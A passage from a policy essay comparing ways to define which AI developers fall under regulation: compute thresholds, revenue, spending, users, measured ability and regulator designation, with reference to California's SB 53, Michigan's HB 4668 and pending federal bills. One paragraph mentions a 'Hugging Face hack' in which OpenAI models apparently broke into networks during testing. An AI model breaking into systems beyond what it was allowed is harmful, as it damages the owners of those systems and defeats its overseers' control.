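The burden on smaller developers would depend on how lawmakers draft the rule. At \$2 per H100-hour, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about \$16 million before experiments and salaries, more than nearly all independent developers can afford. Anthropic's proposal also has a size test, as do California's heavier duties. SB 53's legislative findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

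Independent developers are more likely to adapt someone else's model than to train one from scratch. California's definition of a frontier model adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. On its own, this definition would put a hobbyist who spent \$500 adapting a large open model above the threshold. The law avoids this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A federal rule at $10^{25}$ could copy this wording, but it would also exempt a company that built a much stronger model on top of someone else's, as long as the company's own training stayed below the threshold.

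Sacks's argument is stronger when the duties are heavy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if a rule only requires developers to register, a poorly placed threshold results in some unnecessary paperwork. Rules that prevent a company from deploying a model need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt.

Congress is now considering heavier rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a testing regime for advanced AI and power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release such a model. A firm that had used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train an unremarkable model could reasonably object to needing approval, but would have much less reason to object to filing a form.

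Hashim and colleagues report that a November statement, whose signatories included Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, accused Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". McCandlish expects a threshold of $10^{25}$ to affect Anthropic more than most developers. Both claims could be true, because a rule can cover many of a rich company's models and still cost its poorer competitors a larger share of their budgets.

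### Other triggers

Lawmakers have tried or proposed several alternatives to a compute line. Each makes errors in both directions.

| Trigger | Harmless cases it catches | Dangerous cases it misses | Can officials apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs that failed or used poor methods | Efficient or distilled models, and older models run with much more computation | Yes |
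| Company revenue | Large firms with only a modest model | Laboratories that sell nothing, or whose sales have only just taken off | Yes |
| Spending on AI | Firms that build expensive but narrow systems, such as driving software | Developers who start from somebody else's model | Mostly, from budgets |
| Number of users | Popular but weak chatbots | Every unreleased model | No |
| Measured ability | Models that had seen the test questions in training | Skills that nobody tested, or that appear only with larger token budgets | No |
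| Designation by a regulator | Whatever officials wrongly suspect | Models that officials have not heard of | Only if somebody tells them |

Revenue works best as a second test that excludes small firms, which is how California uses it. The state uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from \$100 million to \$2 billion would escape the heavier duties during the year of the jump. An early draft set the threshold at \$100 million, and the legislature raised it to \$500 million.

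Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets its thresholds in dollars rather than compute. It would cover any organisation that spent at least \$100 million in the past year and at least \$5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At \$2 per H100-hour, \$5 million buys about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold. This single-model test loosens every year, because the same money buys more computation as hardware gets cheaper. The \$100 million test is more informative, because it can pick up the experiments and teacher models that a compute count for one run leaves out. Accountants would still have to decide how to measure spending by a company that trains on its own chips.

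The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several signs of a large developer, including a valuation above \$10 billion, more than \$1 billion raised for AI, more than \$500 million a year spent on AI research, and more than 500 employees working on AI. These tests would cover a well-funded laboratory that keeps its models to itself and has no revenue, whereas SB 53's revenue test misses it. The list also includes a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, which a commission could adjust. The measure has a separate requirement about what the company's AI systems can do.

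A model's measured abilities are closest to what regulators care about, but testing them happens late and can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face hack showed. If a legal duty began only after a test showed that a model could break into networks, OpenAI would not have had that duty until the break-in. Requiring approval before release would also have been too late, because OpenAI had not released the models.

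A regulator's power to designate individual models could in principle correct the errors of every other trigger. The European Commission can already classify a model below its threshold as having systemic risk. But officials must know about a model before they can designate it, so the power is weakest for models that only the developer has seen. It also depends on the regulator's judgement and independence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that until agencies can evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies.

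Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with evaluations to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users to identify the most widely used. For unreleased models, it might be better to place the duties on the developer. Once any one of a company's models crossed a compute or spending threshold, the company would have to report serious incidents involving all its models, whatever their size or stage of training. This would cover a small model distilled from a hidden large one, and officials would not have to decide whether a half-trained model counts. The company would also have to monitor some harmless models. The rule would still miss a company that stayed below every threshold, such as one that ran an open model with huge amounts of computation for each task.
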